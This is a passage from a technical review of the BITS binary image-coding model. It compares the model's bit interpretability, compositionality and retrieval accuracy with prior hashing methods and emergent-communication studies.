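People found a meaning in 20% to 34% of the bits learned by iterative quantization and spectral hashing, which, like BITS, learn without labels. The same share in BITS would be 50 to 90 bits. The true number could be much higher, because the older methods started from hand-designed features, such as colour histograms and edge directions, which capture far less of a picture's content than a trained backbone does. For the same reason, random cuts through the BITS backbone might score well above zero, so the old result can't replace a new control.

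Training with class labels produced the largest share of meaningful bits, but some of these may be class bits, which can also pass this test.

Liu and colleagues also developed an automatic score, which would take little compute to calculate for BITS. It measures how closely human-labelled attributes can reproduce a set of bits, partly by allowing combinations of attributes and partly by matching each bit with a single one. The bits are then matched to a mixture of labelled and random attributes that is equally hard to reproduce. The best method scored 81 on the object pictures, meaning its bits were about as close to the labelled attributes as a mixture of 81% real attributes and 19% noise. The scores broadly agreed with the human judgements, but they describe a whole set of bits, so we could not use them to judge whether bit 0 in particular is readable.

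### Agreeing on a name

Two people who both see a pattern in a gallery of images may see different patterns. In *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, Parikh and Grauman (2011) measured how often this happens. Their system searches for ways to divide images that help tell classes apart, and a person then names the property behind each division.

The researchers generated every division the system could propose for two image collections, one with eight kinds of animals and the other with eight kinds of outdoor scenes. There were 247 divisions for each pairing of a collection with one of two types of image features, colour or layout. Twenty people looked at each division, named the property that changed from one side to the other, and rated how obvious it was. They were not allowed to name objects, scenes or animals.

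The participants rated the property as "obvious" or "somewhat obvious" in 76% of their answers. But even for the 50 most obvious divisions, only about 12 of the 20 people gave the same word, and only about 6 did for the 50 subtlest. Synonyms probably explain part of the disagreement, but a strong impression that a gallery has a pattern is not enough to establish which property it follows. The two descriptions of bit 0 show the same problem.

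Parikh and Grauman found that some divisions helped to distinguish classes even though people could not name them. One had elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side, and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other. They also found that classifiers could be more accurate using all the divisions than using only the nameable ones. A training method that rewards useful divisions therefore does not discourage unnameable ones.

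The nameable divisions did have something in common, though. A statistical model trained on examples of them could predict clearly better than chance whether people could name a new division. A similar model could help decide which of the 256 bits to show people first.

Their way of choosing pictures would also improve the BITS galleries. They arranged pictures by distance from the cut and, at each distance, picked those closest to the median in all other directions, so that as little as possible changes from left to right apart from the property in question. For bit 0, one could arrange pictures of a class by the bit's logit while keeping the other 255 logits as close to their medians as the available pictures allow. If people still appeared on one side only, while the amount of scenery stayed the same, the interpretation of bit 0 as "person" would be much more convincing.

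### Accurate codes with unreadable bits

A code can organise images sensibly even when nobody can interpret its bits. *LLC* (Kusupati, Wallingford and colleagues, 2021) used ImageNet's class labels to train a network that describes each picture in only 20 bits. The method first learns a 20-bit code for each class, then trains the network to predict the code of each picture's class. This second phase uses the same per-bit cross-entropy as BITS, but the target is the class's code instead of the teacher's code for another view.

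To classify a new picture, a program calculates the picture's code and picks the class whose code is nearest in Hamming distance. This method classified 74.5% of the pictures correctly, compared with 77% for the same type of network with an ordinary classifier and 2,048 real numbers per picture.

The codes also reflect similarities between classes. When Kusupati and colleagues grouped the codes of 50 animal classes step by step, starting with the most similar ones, they obtained a plausible family tree in which birds are separate from amphibians and lizards are close to crocodiles. Such a tree requires only that similar animals share many bits, even if no single bit stands for a nameable feature such as scales or feathers.

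Kusupati and colleagues looked for nameable attributes by sorting pictures by the values of single bits, much as in the BITS galleries. They found none that were easy to interpret, and many bits seemed to distinguish between closely related classes instead. They list this as a limitation and contrast it with the more readable bits of Rastegari and colleagues. They suspect that the deep network is responsible, because it can divide images in highly complicated ways that the simple features of earlier work could not. BITS also uses a deep network, so the same concern applies to it.

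Another of their experiments shows that accuracy depends little on readable bits. They gave every class a random 20-bit code and trained the network to predict it. Each bit of a random code has no meaning beyond which classes have a 0 and which have a 1, but the network still classified 66.9% of the pictures correctly. Learning the codes instead of assigning them at random raised accuracy by less than eight percentage points.

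LLC trains each bit to take the same value for every image in a class. On average the network gets 19.2 of the 20 bits right, so a bit differs from its class's value in only about 4% of cases, and each of these differences is an error. Such a bit cannot reliably separate images of tench with anglers from other images of tench. BITS, by contrast, has no target that holds a bit constant within a class, and its galleries contain both values in every class shown.

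The negative result also makes the BITS galleries somewhat more impressive, because if every binary code produced readable galleries, Kusupati and colleagues should have found some easily. The strength of this comparison again depends on how many bits each group examined before choosing which to print.

### Newer codes with attributes in mind

Some recent image search methods are designed to produce readable bits. They mostly use fine-grained collections, in which all the classes are of one kind, such as bird species or aircraft models.

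*ConceptHash* (2024) divides the code into short sub-codes and uses attention maps to show which part of a picture each sub-code depends on. In an experiment with three sub-codes of two bits each, the maps highlighted the head, body and wings of birds, and parts such as headlights and wheels on cars, although the network had no labels for these parts. But an attention map shows only where the information is. The four possible values of a two-bit wing sub-code could stand for colours, shapes or nothing nameable, and the map looks much the same in each case.

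In *Learning Attribute-Aware Hash Codes for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval via Query Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) assign each bit its own query, a learned vector that collects information from the relevant parts of a picture. The network compresses what each query collects into a single bit. As evidence that the bits are meaningful, they show groups of pictures retrieved with one randomly selected bit and describe them with phrases such as "red birds", "fried eggs" and "long beak". Selecting the bit at random is clearly better than choosing it without explanation, but the groups do not show how many red birds have the opposite value for that bit.

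*Attribute-Aware Deep Hashing with Self-Consistency for Large-Scale Fine-Grained Image Retrieval* (2023), which presents an earlier method in the same line of work, reports how many labelled attributes, such as details of a garment, the first 20 search results share with the query. The score gives more weight to results near the top and has a maximum of 1. The method scored 0.405, compared with 0.296 for iterative quantization and 0.374 for the best competing method. These searches use the whole code, so the improvement does not show that any single bit matches an attribute.

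Both methods train on pairs of pictures labeled as the same class or different classes, and their losses encourage all pictures of a class to have the same code. A bit for red birds may therefore be shared by several species and still have the same value for every picture of a given species. Such a bit is an attribute in the usual sense but not a reusable factor, because it would not distinguish, for example, the red males of a species from the brown females.

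Neither Wang and colleagues nor the earlier paper scores single bits against attribute labels. Such a test would take little new work, because both use a set of 11,788 bird pictures already labelled for 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

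## Do bit patterns work like a language?

Zaher and colleagues describe the training of BITS as communication between teacher and student, and call its codes a "discrete language". A language needs more than a few readable symbols. Its words must keep their meaning from one sentence to the next, and people must be able to understand a new sentence from the words in it. Researchers in emergent communication study whether codes with these properties arise when neural networks have to exchange messages to solve a task. They have repeatedly found networks that communicate almost perfectly with messages that mean nothing to people.

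### The referential game

The standard experiment is the referential game, which goes back to signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One network, the sender, receives a target picture and outputs a message made of discrete symbols. A second network, the receiver, gets the message and several pictures, and has to pick out the target from the other pictures, called distractors. Training rewards only correct choices, so nobody decides in advance what a symbol stands for.

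Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, pointed out that this game closely resembles self-supervised learning. In the self-supervised method SimCLR, two copies of a network receive different views of the same pictures. Training makes the outputs similar for two views of one picture and dissimilar for different pictures. This amounts to a referential game in which the messages are vectors of real numbers and the distractors are the other pictures in the batch.

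The messages in BITS are discrete, as in the game, but the student never receives them. It predicts the teacher's code from its own view instead of choosing between pictures. The coding rate, rather than distractors, makes different pictures get different codes. The teacher and student are also not separate parties, since the teacher is an average of the student's past weights. The code has no word order, because a 1 in position 3 has nothing in common with a 1 in position 9, while a word can move to another place in a sentence.

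A code can do well in the referential game without any recognisable content. Suppose the sender assigns 2,048 symbols to pictures arbitrarily but evenly, and the receiver can work out every picture's symbol. With 127 distractors, the target is usually the only picture with its symbol, so the receiver will be right about 97% of the time. If the sender instead correctly named the target's class from 1,000 equally common classes, the receiver would be right only about 94% of the time, because distractors would share the target's message more often.

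### Communicating about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, showed that networks end up with codes of this kind. They rebuilt a game by Lazaridou and colleagues in which a sender and a receiver each see two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and the sender has 100 symbols to indicate the target. In one version, both networks see the same two photographs. In the other, the receiver sees a different beaver and a different bayonet, which should force the sender to signal the kind of object.

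After training, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the photographs with vectors of random noise, which depict nothing. Networks trained on identical photographs still chose correctly 95% of the time, and those trained on different photographs 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The second pair did better on noise than on its training task, where it scored 83%.

To see what the networks had learned, Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated how similar each network's internal representations of any two pictures were. In the game with identical photographs, these similarities correlated at 0.98 between sender and receiver. They correlated at only 0.33 with the similarities in the input, although the input came from a network trained to recognise objects. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender. A picture of a cabin in a field and a picture of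 a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender.

For more than 99% of the noise pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the other vector became the target. The symbols therefore seem to have expressed a comparison, such as "the one with the higher value", rather than a property of the target alone. BITS codes cannot express such a comparison, because the teacher computes each code from a single view. But teacher and student could still match closely without encoding what a picture shows.

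Dessì and colleagues also showed the sender only the target, so it couldn't compare the target with the other pictures. They trained both networks from scratch on ImageNet. Each message was one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to pick out the target from among 127 distractors, so guessing at random would succeed 0.8% of the time. In some runs, both networks saw the same target picture. In others, each saw its own cropped, recoloured and blurred view of it, as in SimCLR and BITS. The tests used unaltered pictures.

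| Training | ImageNet pictures | Pictures from 80 new classes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same picture, separate visual networks | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Same picture, shared visual network | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Different views, separate visual networks | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Different views, shared visual network | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

Training on different views reduced success on noise to chance and lowered success on real pictures by about ten percentage points. On new classes, the networks trained on identical pictures lost less than half a point, which is consistent with a code for fine pixel detail, since such a code should work equally well for any kind of object. Those trained on different views lost 8.5 to 9.5 points, as one would expect if their symbols depended on what the pictures show.

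The sender also learned useful visual features only when trained with different views. A linear classifier trained on those features recognised 59% to 60% of ImageNet pictures, close to the 60.6% for SimCLR. When the sender was trained without different views, the classifier recognised fewer than 5%.

### What the symbols stood for

A code may fail on noise, as it should, and still be impossible to interpret, so Dessì and colleagues compared the symbols with ImageNet's class labels. They calculated the mutual information between symbol and class and divided it by the average entropy of the two to get a score between 0 and 1. The separate networks trained on different views scored 0.58, almost the same as the 0.59 from a standard clustering of SimCLR's features into 2,048 groups.

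These scores are less impressive than they look, because assigning symbols evenly at random would score about 0.51. With about 50,000 test pictures, each symbol gets only about 24 on average, too few to cover 1,000 classes. Dessì and colleagues confirmed that 0.58 is significantly above chance. They also used WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts, to measure how similar the classes of two pictures with the same symbol are, on a scale from 0 to 1. For separate networks, this similarity was 0.18 after training with different views and 0.08 after training without them. For the shared network trained on identical pictures, neither measure differed significantly from chance.

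They also printed random pictures for each of the nine most frequent symbols. Some groups had a clear theme, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors or objects that glow in the dark. Others were vaguer, such as artefacts with simple, flat shapes, and two groups overlapped, one showing living things in grass and the other mammals in grass. These themes do not match ImageNet classes, and several cut across them, as a reusable factor would. The most frequent symbols also suited pictures from the new classes. But each message was a single symbol, so "bird" and "on a branch" had no separate symbols that could be reused in other combinations.

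These results make it unlikely that BITS, which also trains on altered views, encodes mainly pixel detail. They don't imply that its bits correspond to concepts we can name, because even the symbols that failed on noise were only partly interpretable.

Zaher and colleagues do not report a noise test, and one for BITS would have to differ slightly from the original. The teacher and student have nearly the same weights by the end of training, so they would give the same picture nearly the same code even if it were pure noise. A fair test would be to make two views of each of 128 noise pictures and check whether the code the student predicts from one view is closest to the teacher's code for the other view of that picture. A success rate far above the 0.8% expected by chance would suggest that the code relies on low-level detail that survives cropping and recolouring.

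### Robust hashes

*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (Mihai and Hare, 2021) distinguishes messages that describe a picture from hashes, short codes that identify a picture without describing it. *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (Mihai and Hare, 2019) called hashing an optimal, "if very unhuman", way to play referential games.

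Their sender describes small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, in up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 100. The receiver ranks the target and 127 distractors by how well they fit the message. If the message describes a yellow car, other cars should rank high, but if it is only a hash, the other pictures should rank in random order. The top five would then include about 1.4 pictures of the target's class on average, counting the target itself and a tenth of the other four. If the message fully conveyed the class, all five would belong to it.

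| What the networks see | Visual network | Target ranked first | Top five from target's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | Trained in the game | 94% | 1.50 |
| Sender's picture rotated | Trained in the game | 92% | 1.59 |
| Different views for sender and receiver | Trained in the game | 72% | 2.00 |
| Same pictures | Pre-trained with labels | 90% | 1.86 |
| Different views for sender and receiver | Pre-trained with labels | 48% | 2.14 |

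When both networks saw the same pictures and learned only from the game, the messages were close to a pure hash. Giving the networks different views raised the number of matching pictures to 2.00. This is more than label pre-training achieved without different views, but still much closer to what a hash would give than to what a full description of the class would give.

The receiver found the target 72% of the time, but knowing only the class would have let it do so just 7% of the time, so the messages evidently contained something besides the class. Mihai and Hare could not tell whether this extra information described the object or was "some robust hashing scheme". The same uncertainty applies to BITS, whose objective Zaher and colleagues call "hashing-like". BITS codes do well in searches for pictures of the same class, so they are not pure hashes, but they could combine information about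 the class with a robust fingerprint of the picture.

Mihai and Hare found that a second task helps too. When the sender also had to work out how far its picture was rotated, which is hard without recognising what the picture shows, the top five contained an average of 2.05 matching pictures, and the receiver still found the target 72% of the time. In the 2019 paper, they explain that the two tasks were difficult to train together because the game rewards features that behave like hash codes, while the rotation task needs more structured ones.

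### What the task guarantees

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that the referential game allows networks to learn hashes, so imperfect training is not the only possible explanation for them. They call a code semantically consistent if two random pictures with the same message are, on average, more alike than two pictures chosen at random from the whole set. They compared the referential game (discrimination) with reconstruction, in which the receiver has to produce the picture from the message alone and the error is the squared distance from the original.

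For example, a sender might have only two messages for four pictures that differ only in brightness, with values of 1, 2, 9 and 10.

| Pictures that share a message | Chance that a random distractor has the target's message | Average reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 9 and 10 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 and 10; 2 and 9 | 50% | 16.25 |

In reconstruction, the receiver does best by outputting the average of the pictures that share the message. With the first grouping, the averages are 1.5 and 9.5, both close to the originals. With the second, both averages are 5.5, so the message is useless. But in a discrimination game with one distractor, the lowest possible loss depends only on how often the distractor has the same message as the target. This probability is Σ P(m)², where P(m) is the share of pictures with message m, and it is the same for both groupings.

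Ben Zion and colleagues proved two results for receivers that can use any rule. In discrimination, a code that uses every message equally often is optimal, regardless of which pictures share a message. In reconstruction, every optimal code is semantically consistent, as long as the sender can produce at least one consistent code.

Real networks trained on discrimination did better than this worst case. On drawings of simple shapes, pictures with the same message varied 18% less than if the messages had been shuffled among the pictures. After training on reconstruction, they varied 48% less. But the measure uses pixel distances between pictures, so two photographs of anglers in different places would count as very different. Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume such distances reflect meaning.

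Neither theorem covers BITS, because the analysis leaves out games in which sender and receiver see different views. BITS is closer to the discrimination game, since it has no decoder and its coding rate rewards spreading the codes out, regardless of which images get similar codes. Requiring agreement between views rules out groupings based on details that change from one view to another, but it would still allow an arbitrary division of the classes.

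The definition also needs adapting for 256-bit codes. If almost every picture has its own code, the code is trivially consistent because hardly any two pictures share a message. Ben Zion and colleagues offer a stricter version that compares pictures with similar messages. For BITS, similar messages could be codes a small Hamming distance apart.

### Measuring combinations

A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. The most common measure is topographic similarity, the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in messages over all pairs of pictures. For pictures with labelled attributes and binary codes, we can measure these differences by counting the attributes and the bits that differ in each pair.

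Positional disentanglement, one of five measures that Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) use in *CtD*, tests whether each position in the message corresponds to one attribute. For each position, we take its mutual information with the attribute it matches best, subtract its mutual information with the second best, and divide by the position's entropy. The score is the average over all positions.

Consider four equally common pictures, two attributes (the class and whether a person is present) and three possible codes:

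| | Class bit and person bit | Class bit and XOR of class and person | Class bit twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tench alone | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| Tench with angler | 01 | 01 | 00 |
| Horn alone | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Horn with player | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| **Topographic similarity** | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Positional disentanglement** | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The four pictures form six pairs. Taken in order from the top of the table, the pairs differ in 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1 attributes. In the first code, they differ in the same numbers of bits, so the correlation is 1. In the second code, they differ in 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1 bits, so the correlation is −0.5. For example, the tench alone and the horn with a player differ in both attributes but in only one bit.

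The class bit scores 1 on positional disentanglement in every code. The XOR bit scores 0 because it has no mutual information with either attribute, so the second code averages 0.5. The third code gets a perfect score even though it contains no information about people, so this measure does not detect missing attributes.

Topographic similarity also differed between the two training tasks that Ben Zion and colleagues compared. On the drawings of shapes, it was 0.34 for networks trained on reconstruction and 0.09 for networks trained on discrimination, although the discrimination networks found the target about twice as often (62% compared with 32%). On handwritten digits, which have fewer attributes to combine, there was almost no difference.

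To apply these measures to BITS, we would need attribute labels for many pictures, like those used in reverse probing. The 50,000 validation pictures form 1.25 billion pairs, but a random sample of a million would be enough. The harder problem is that topographic similarity can be high even if no single bit means anything. Two feature vectors at an angle of 60 degrees differ on average in a third of random-hyperplane bits, or about 85 of 256, and vectors at smaller angles differ in fewer. These bits therefore preserve the similarities the backbone has learned. A high score for BITS would be evidence of composition only if it clearly exceeded the score of random-hyperplane codes from the same backbone. As in the tests of single bits, both pictures in a pair should come from the same class.

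Positional disentanglement scores individual bits, but the scores depend heavily on the list of attributes. If the list includes both "person" and "human", a bit that perfectly encodes "person" will have nearly the same mutual information with both and score close to zero. We would have to merge near-synonyms first and correct for chance matches, as in any search over many attributes.

Good scores on existing measures of compositionality and disentanglement would not establish that bit patterns work like a language, either. When Xu and colleagues tested new combinations of familiar factors, these measures did not correlate with how well the simple classifiers performed.

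A similar test of BITS would be to remove all pictures of French horn players from ImageNet, train the model on the rest, and compute codes for the removed pictures. If the code is compositional, their codes should combine the bits typical of horns with the person bit identified in other classes. The existing model cannot be used for this test because it was trained on many pictures of horn players.

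### Combining symbols for photographs

*SimSiam Naming Game* (Hoang, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2024) studies a set-up close to that of BITS. Two networks of different sizes receive separately altered views of a photograph, and each produces a message of ten symbols. Training makes the two messages more similar, as well as the internal representations that the networks derive from them. Neither network has to pick out a target, but the loss contrasts each message with those for other pictures in the batch.

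Hoang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to recognise an image's class from its message alone. On 20 ImageNet classes, it was right about 42% of the time, compared with 27% for messages from a referential game and 26% for those from a reconstruction game. On CIFAR-10, their results table gives 59% for their method, compared with 23% and 39% for the other two, but the text gives 51% for their method.

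This suggests that aligning two views, as BITS does, preserves more class information than picking out a target. A code could convey the class with an arbitrary string for each one, so the result is not evidence of composition. Both networks also started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. The two networks' messages overlapped by only 0.22 on the ImageNet pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 on CIFAR-10. Hoang and colleagues leave better measures of compositionality and tests of new combinations to future work.

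Carmeli and colleagues argue that discrete symbols alone are not enough to produce composition, and that networks should first learn to break pictures down into concepts. In the first step of their method, the sender receives several targets that share a single concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It averages their representations and chooses words from a learned codebook. Because the shapes differ, the message can only usefully convey "blue". In the second step, the sender combines words from the codebook to describe pictures with several concepts. The tests use combinations that did not occur in training.

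The method was applied to five datasets, including COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For COCO, 80 concepts were used, and a phrase such as "dog and frisbee" would consist of two. Accuracy and compositionality were perfect on several datasets. In some cases the second step worked without further training.

The method needs labels, though, to identify which pictures share a concept. BITS has no such labels, and its two views always come from the same photograph. When the student's view shows only the head of a tench, the easiest way to predict a person bit in the teacher's code is to learn that tench usually appear with anglers, which links the two properties. Only photographs that break this pattern encourage the model to separate them.

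Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville (2025), in *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models*, demonstrated composition by generating pictures. They fine-tuned DINOv2 without labels to encode an image as a sequence of tokens. The longest version uses 512 tokens per image, each from a vocabulary of 256, for a capacity of 4,096 bits, 16 times that of BITS. They then trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce pictures from these codes.

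Lavoie and colleagues combined pairs of pictures by taking some tokens from the code of one and the rest from the code of the other. Mixing the codes of a jellyfish and a mushroom produced coherent pictures with features of both, and so did mixing those of a komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, and a plate of carbonara. The researchers say the usual continuous representations do not allow such flexible combinations.

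These examples are selected and do not establish what any single token stands for. The generator also receives the average of all the token vectors, so taking a random half of the tokens from each picture gives an input that is, on average, midway between those of the two originals. A blend of the two pictures would therefore be unsurprising even if no token had its own meaning. The tokens do provide many different ways to mix the same two pictures. A stricter test would change the same few tokens in the codes of many pictures and check whether the same property changes each time.

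The same experiment would work for BITS if someone trained a generator on its 256-bit codes. Flipping bit 0 should then add or remove a person in pictures of any class without changing the object.

### Combinations in BITS

Zaher and colleagues report no test of composition, although they write that their galleries support "a compositional representation of visual concepts". Each gallery sorts pictures by one bit, so none shows what happens when two bits vary together. Even if bit 0 tracks people and bit 17 tracks whether something is in the air, the two together might not pick out people in the air. For example, bit 0 might respond to people only in pictures taken on the ground.

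A first test could use the trained model without changing it. Researchers could name two bits for what they seem to represent in some classes, predict what images with each of the four combinations should show, and check the predictions on other classes. For bits 0 and 17, pictures of parachutists would be a good place to start.

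## How do binary codes compare with continuous features in accuracy and search?

Zaher and colleagues designed BITS mainly to train a better backbone, and most of their experiments test the backbone instead of the code. Comparing the backbones of BITS, DINO and SimDINO shows whether training with binary messages helps, but not how good the binary code is. To measure that, we have to search with the code itself and compare the results with those from the backbone's 768 real numbers.

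### Training with binary messages

Zaher and colleagues trained the same vision transformer (ViT-B/16) with each method for 100 epochs on ImageNet, using the same software.

| Training method | Search (mAP) | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Linear-probe accuracy | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 35.68 | 72.39% | 76.3% | 233 |
| SimDINO | 38.62 | 69.52% | 75.3% | 156 |
| BITS without restarts | 43.44 | 73.32% | 76.7% | 250 |
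| BITS with restarts | 50.64 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 358 |

A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns a picture to the most common class among the most similar training pictures. BITS with restarts beats DINO by only 1.1 points with this classifier and 1.5 points with a linear probe, but by 15 points in search. The gaps can differ this much partly because search is a stricter test. As Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hashing-Baseline*, a search has to rank all relevant items ahead of all irrelevant ones, while a classifier only has to get the top label right.

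When "relevant" means "of the same class", a reusable factor can lower the search score, even though Zaher and colleagues call search "a natural benchmark" for representations that keep several factors apart. If the code for the eight photographs of tench and French horns from the beginning consists of the class bit alone, every search ranks the three other pictures of the same class first, and the mAP is 100%. If we add a perfect person bit, a search from a held tench finds the other held tench at distance 0, but the two unheld tench and the two horns with players are all at distance 1. With ties in random order, the mAP falls to 84%. The high search score of BITS therefore shows that its backbone places pictures of the same class close together, which does not require factors shared between classes.

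The size of the lead also depends on how well the competing methods were trained. The lead over DINO is more trustworthy than the lead over SimDINO, because the DINO scores are close to those Wu and colleagues reported for the same network and number of epochs, while the SimDINO scores are clearly lower. Wu and colleagues' SimDINO scores were 74.9% with nearest neighbours and 77.3% with a linear probe. BITS with restarts is 1.4 points below the first figure and 0.5 points above the second. Zaher and colleagues used batches of 256 images instead of 512, but Wu and colleagues lost only 1.4 points of nearest-neighbour accuracy when they made the same change with a smaller network. There are no comparable outside results for checking the search scores.

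Results are similar on tasks that depend on parts of an image. Both BITS variants reached an average precision of 2.8 at finding objects without labels, compared with 2.2 for SimDINO and 1.8 for DINO. At tracking objects through a video, BITS without restarts scored 62.8 and SimDINO and DINO scored about 62, but Wu and colleagues had earlier reported 63.0 for both SimDINO and DINO.

Zaher and colleagues also compared BITS with DINOv2, which adds training on patches. DINOv2 scored 75.93% with nearest neighbours and 76.8% with a linear probe. BITS with restarts was much better in search and slightly better on the probe, but worse with nearest neighbours. They caution that a controlled comparison would have to match all training factors. Their hybrid of BITS and patch training beat DINOv2 on all three measures, scoring 76.66% with nearest neighbours and 78% on the probe. However, high accuracy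 does not require binary messages, since Wu and colleagues reached 78.1% with nearest neighbours and 79.7% on the probe with SimDINOv2, which trains on patches using continuous targets. They trained it for 100 epochs with larger batches.

### Does a wider spread explain the gains?

The effective dimension in the table measures how evenly the variance of the backbone's features is spread over directions. If two directions share the variance equally, it is 2, and if one of them has 90%, it is 1.22. Zaher and colleagues link the higher effective dimension of BITS to its ability to represent several factors at once.

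Search scores do not closely follow spread as measured by effective dimension. SimDINO has a much lower effective dimension than DINO but a higher search score. BITS without restarts has nearly the same effective dimension as DINO, but its search score is almost eight points higher. The methods fall in the same order on effective rank, a second measure of spread, with SimDINO at 324, DINO at 400, BITS without restarts at 404 and BITS with restarts at 480. BITS with restarts, which has the widest spread, was the worst at recognising unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

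### Birds, food and plants

BITS keeps some of its lead on images that resemble ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of images of the same classes, BITS with restarts scored 52.9 in search, compared with 38.77 for DINO. On COCO, whose images often contain several objects, BITS scored 85.31 and DINO scored 83.59, and restarts no longer made a difference.

Zaher and colleagues then used four specialised datasets whose classes differ in small details. They froze each backbone and trained a linear probe on its features.

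| Frozen backbone | Birds525 | Food101 | iNat2019 (species) | PlantNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 87.05% | 75.59% | 36.63% | 67.66% |
| SimDINO | 92% | 75.79% | 36.2% | 67.18% |
| BITS without restarts | 95.66% | 81.52% | 53.2% | 72.16% |
| BITS with restarts | 84.15% | 74.78% | 29.74% | 63.45% |

BITS without restarts is the most accurate model on all four datasets, leading by more than 16 points on iNat2019. The version with restarts is the least accurate on all four, although it was the best model on ImageNet. Zaher and colleagues describe a trade-off in which restarts make the representation more factorised but also more specific to its training images.

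The lead of the variant without restarts depends on the linear probe. With nearest neighbours, it led on none of the four collections, and its 36.47% on iNat2019 fell between DINO's 35.25% and SimDINO's 37.1%. In search, it led only on food. This suggests that the features contain the useful information, but that it has little influence on which pictures are close together. A linear probe can give that information more weight.

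Some of the gap may also come from how the probes were trained. A probe usually beats nearest neighbours, as it does for all four models on ImageNet, but SimDINO's probe did slightly worse than nearest neighbours on both birds and iNat2019. The probes may therefore not have fully used the continuous models' features. Zaher and colleagues report that BITS without restarts leads from the first steps of probe training to the end, on birds and plants and also with a small nonlinear classifier.

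After each model trained for another ten epochs on unlabelled pictures from the new collection, the probe accuracy of BITS with restarts on iNat2019 rose from 29.74% to 49.01%, close to the 54.39% of the variant without restarts. It also became the best model for search on all four collections. DINO's accuracy on iNat2019 fell to 24.82%. Zaher and colleagues suggest that a factorised representation is easier to adapt because a change affects only some of its dimensions, but they did not test this. Wu and colleagues found that DINO's training is sensitive to its settings and did far worse than SimDINO's on a dataset a tenth the size of ImageNet, which could explain DINO's decline more simply.

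These results are mixed evidence for the claim that BITS learns reusable factors. Properties such as stripes or a long beak would help to recognise species the model has never seen, so the probe results of BITS without restarts are consistent with features that contain such properties. But the probe combines 768 real numbers and can use directions that don't match any property we could name. The published bits probably come from the variant with restarts, which transfers worst, and if its factors are specific to ImageNet, they are reusable only in a narrow sense.

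Poor transfer does not refute the claim either, because a bit that reliably detects people in plant photographs could still be useless for telling one plant from another. A direct test would be to check whether bit 0 separates plant pictures with a hand holding the leaf from those without one, as it does for pictures of tench.

### Searching with the code itself

Zaher and colleagues also searched ImageNet with the 256-bit code instead of the backbone's features, then with only part of the code. The storage figures are based on an assumed 32 bits per real number.

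| Representation | Storage per picture | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 768 real numbers | 3,072 bytes | 50.64 |
| 256 bits | 32 bytes | 47.59 |
| 128 bits | 16 bytes | 45.97 |
| 64 bits | 8 bytes | 43.73 |
| 32 bits | 4 bytes | 40.35 |

The full code takes up 1/96 of the space of the continuous features and loses only three points of accuracy. Even 32 bits outperform the full features of DINO and SimDINO, although this compares a model that presumably uses restarts with two that do not.

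The search score falls slowly as bits are removed. Zaher and colleagues conclude that search relies on information distributed across the code rather than on a small group of important bits. The bits also overlap in the class information they carry. Search with only 32 of the 256 bits keeps 85% of the score, so most of the class information in the other 224 must already be in those 32.

Both readings can be true, and both are consistent with the finding that the bits are nearly independent in small groups. About ten independent bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 classes. Once the class is known, ten more bits that depend only on the class add no information, even if any two of the twenty bits are independent. In practice some bits are wrong, so extra bits still help correct the errors.

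Search accuracy would also decline slowly as codes get shorter if no bit had a meaning. With random-hyperplane bits, a shorter code only gives a rougher estimate of the angle between two feature vectors. For a true angle of 60 degrees, the typical error is about 5 degrees with 256 bits and 15 degrees with 32.

Searching for an attribute would be more informative than searching for a class. Suppose we search only tench pictures and count a result as relevant if it matches the query on whether a person is present. If a single bit carries this information, a random selection of 32 bits will omit it seven times out of eight, and the score should usually drop to chance. If the score instead drops slowly as bits are removed, many bits must carry some information about people. Zaher and colleagues report only searches by class and do not say how they chose which bits to keep.

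### Short codes for existing models

CroVCA, the hashing method from Moummad and colleagues, has an objective much like that of BITS, but it adds a binary code to an existing backbone instead of training one from scratch. A network of two or three layers turns the backbone's features into bits, and its final normalisation step keeps the bits balanced. The backbone either stays frozen or receives small trainable additions to its weights. Training takes five epochs, or less than two minutes for 16-bit codes on COCO.

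In these tests, only the stored images have binary codes. The query keeps its unrounded outputs, so bits that the network predicts with low confidence count for less. This makes the search more accurate than comparing two binary codes.

The table shows results for the released version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million pictures. Each picture has one class in CIFAR10 and ImageNet100 but can have several labels in the other collections. The last column comes from *Hashing-Baseline*, which trains no neural network. It reduces the features to their 16 main directions, rotates these at random and turns each resulting value into a bit according to whether it is above or below zero.

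| Collection | Original features | 16 bits, CroVCA trained on the collection | 16 bits, CroVCA trained on ImageNet | 16 bits, *Hashing-Baseline* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 95.4 | 98.6 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| ImageNet100 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 79.9 | not tested |
| COCO | 88.3 | 87.5 | 82.8 | 74.9 |
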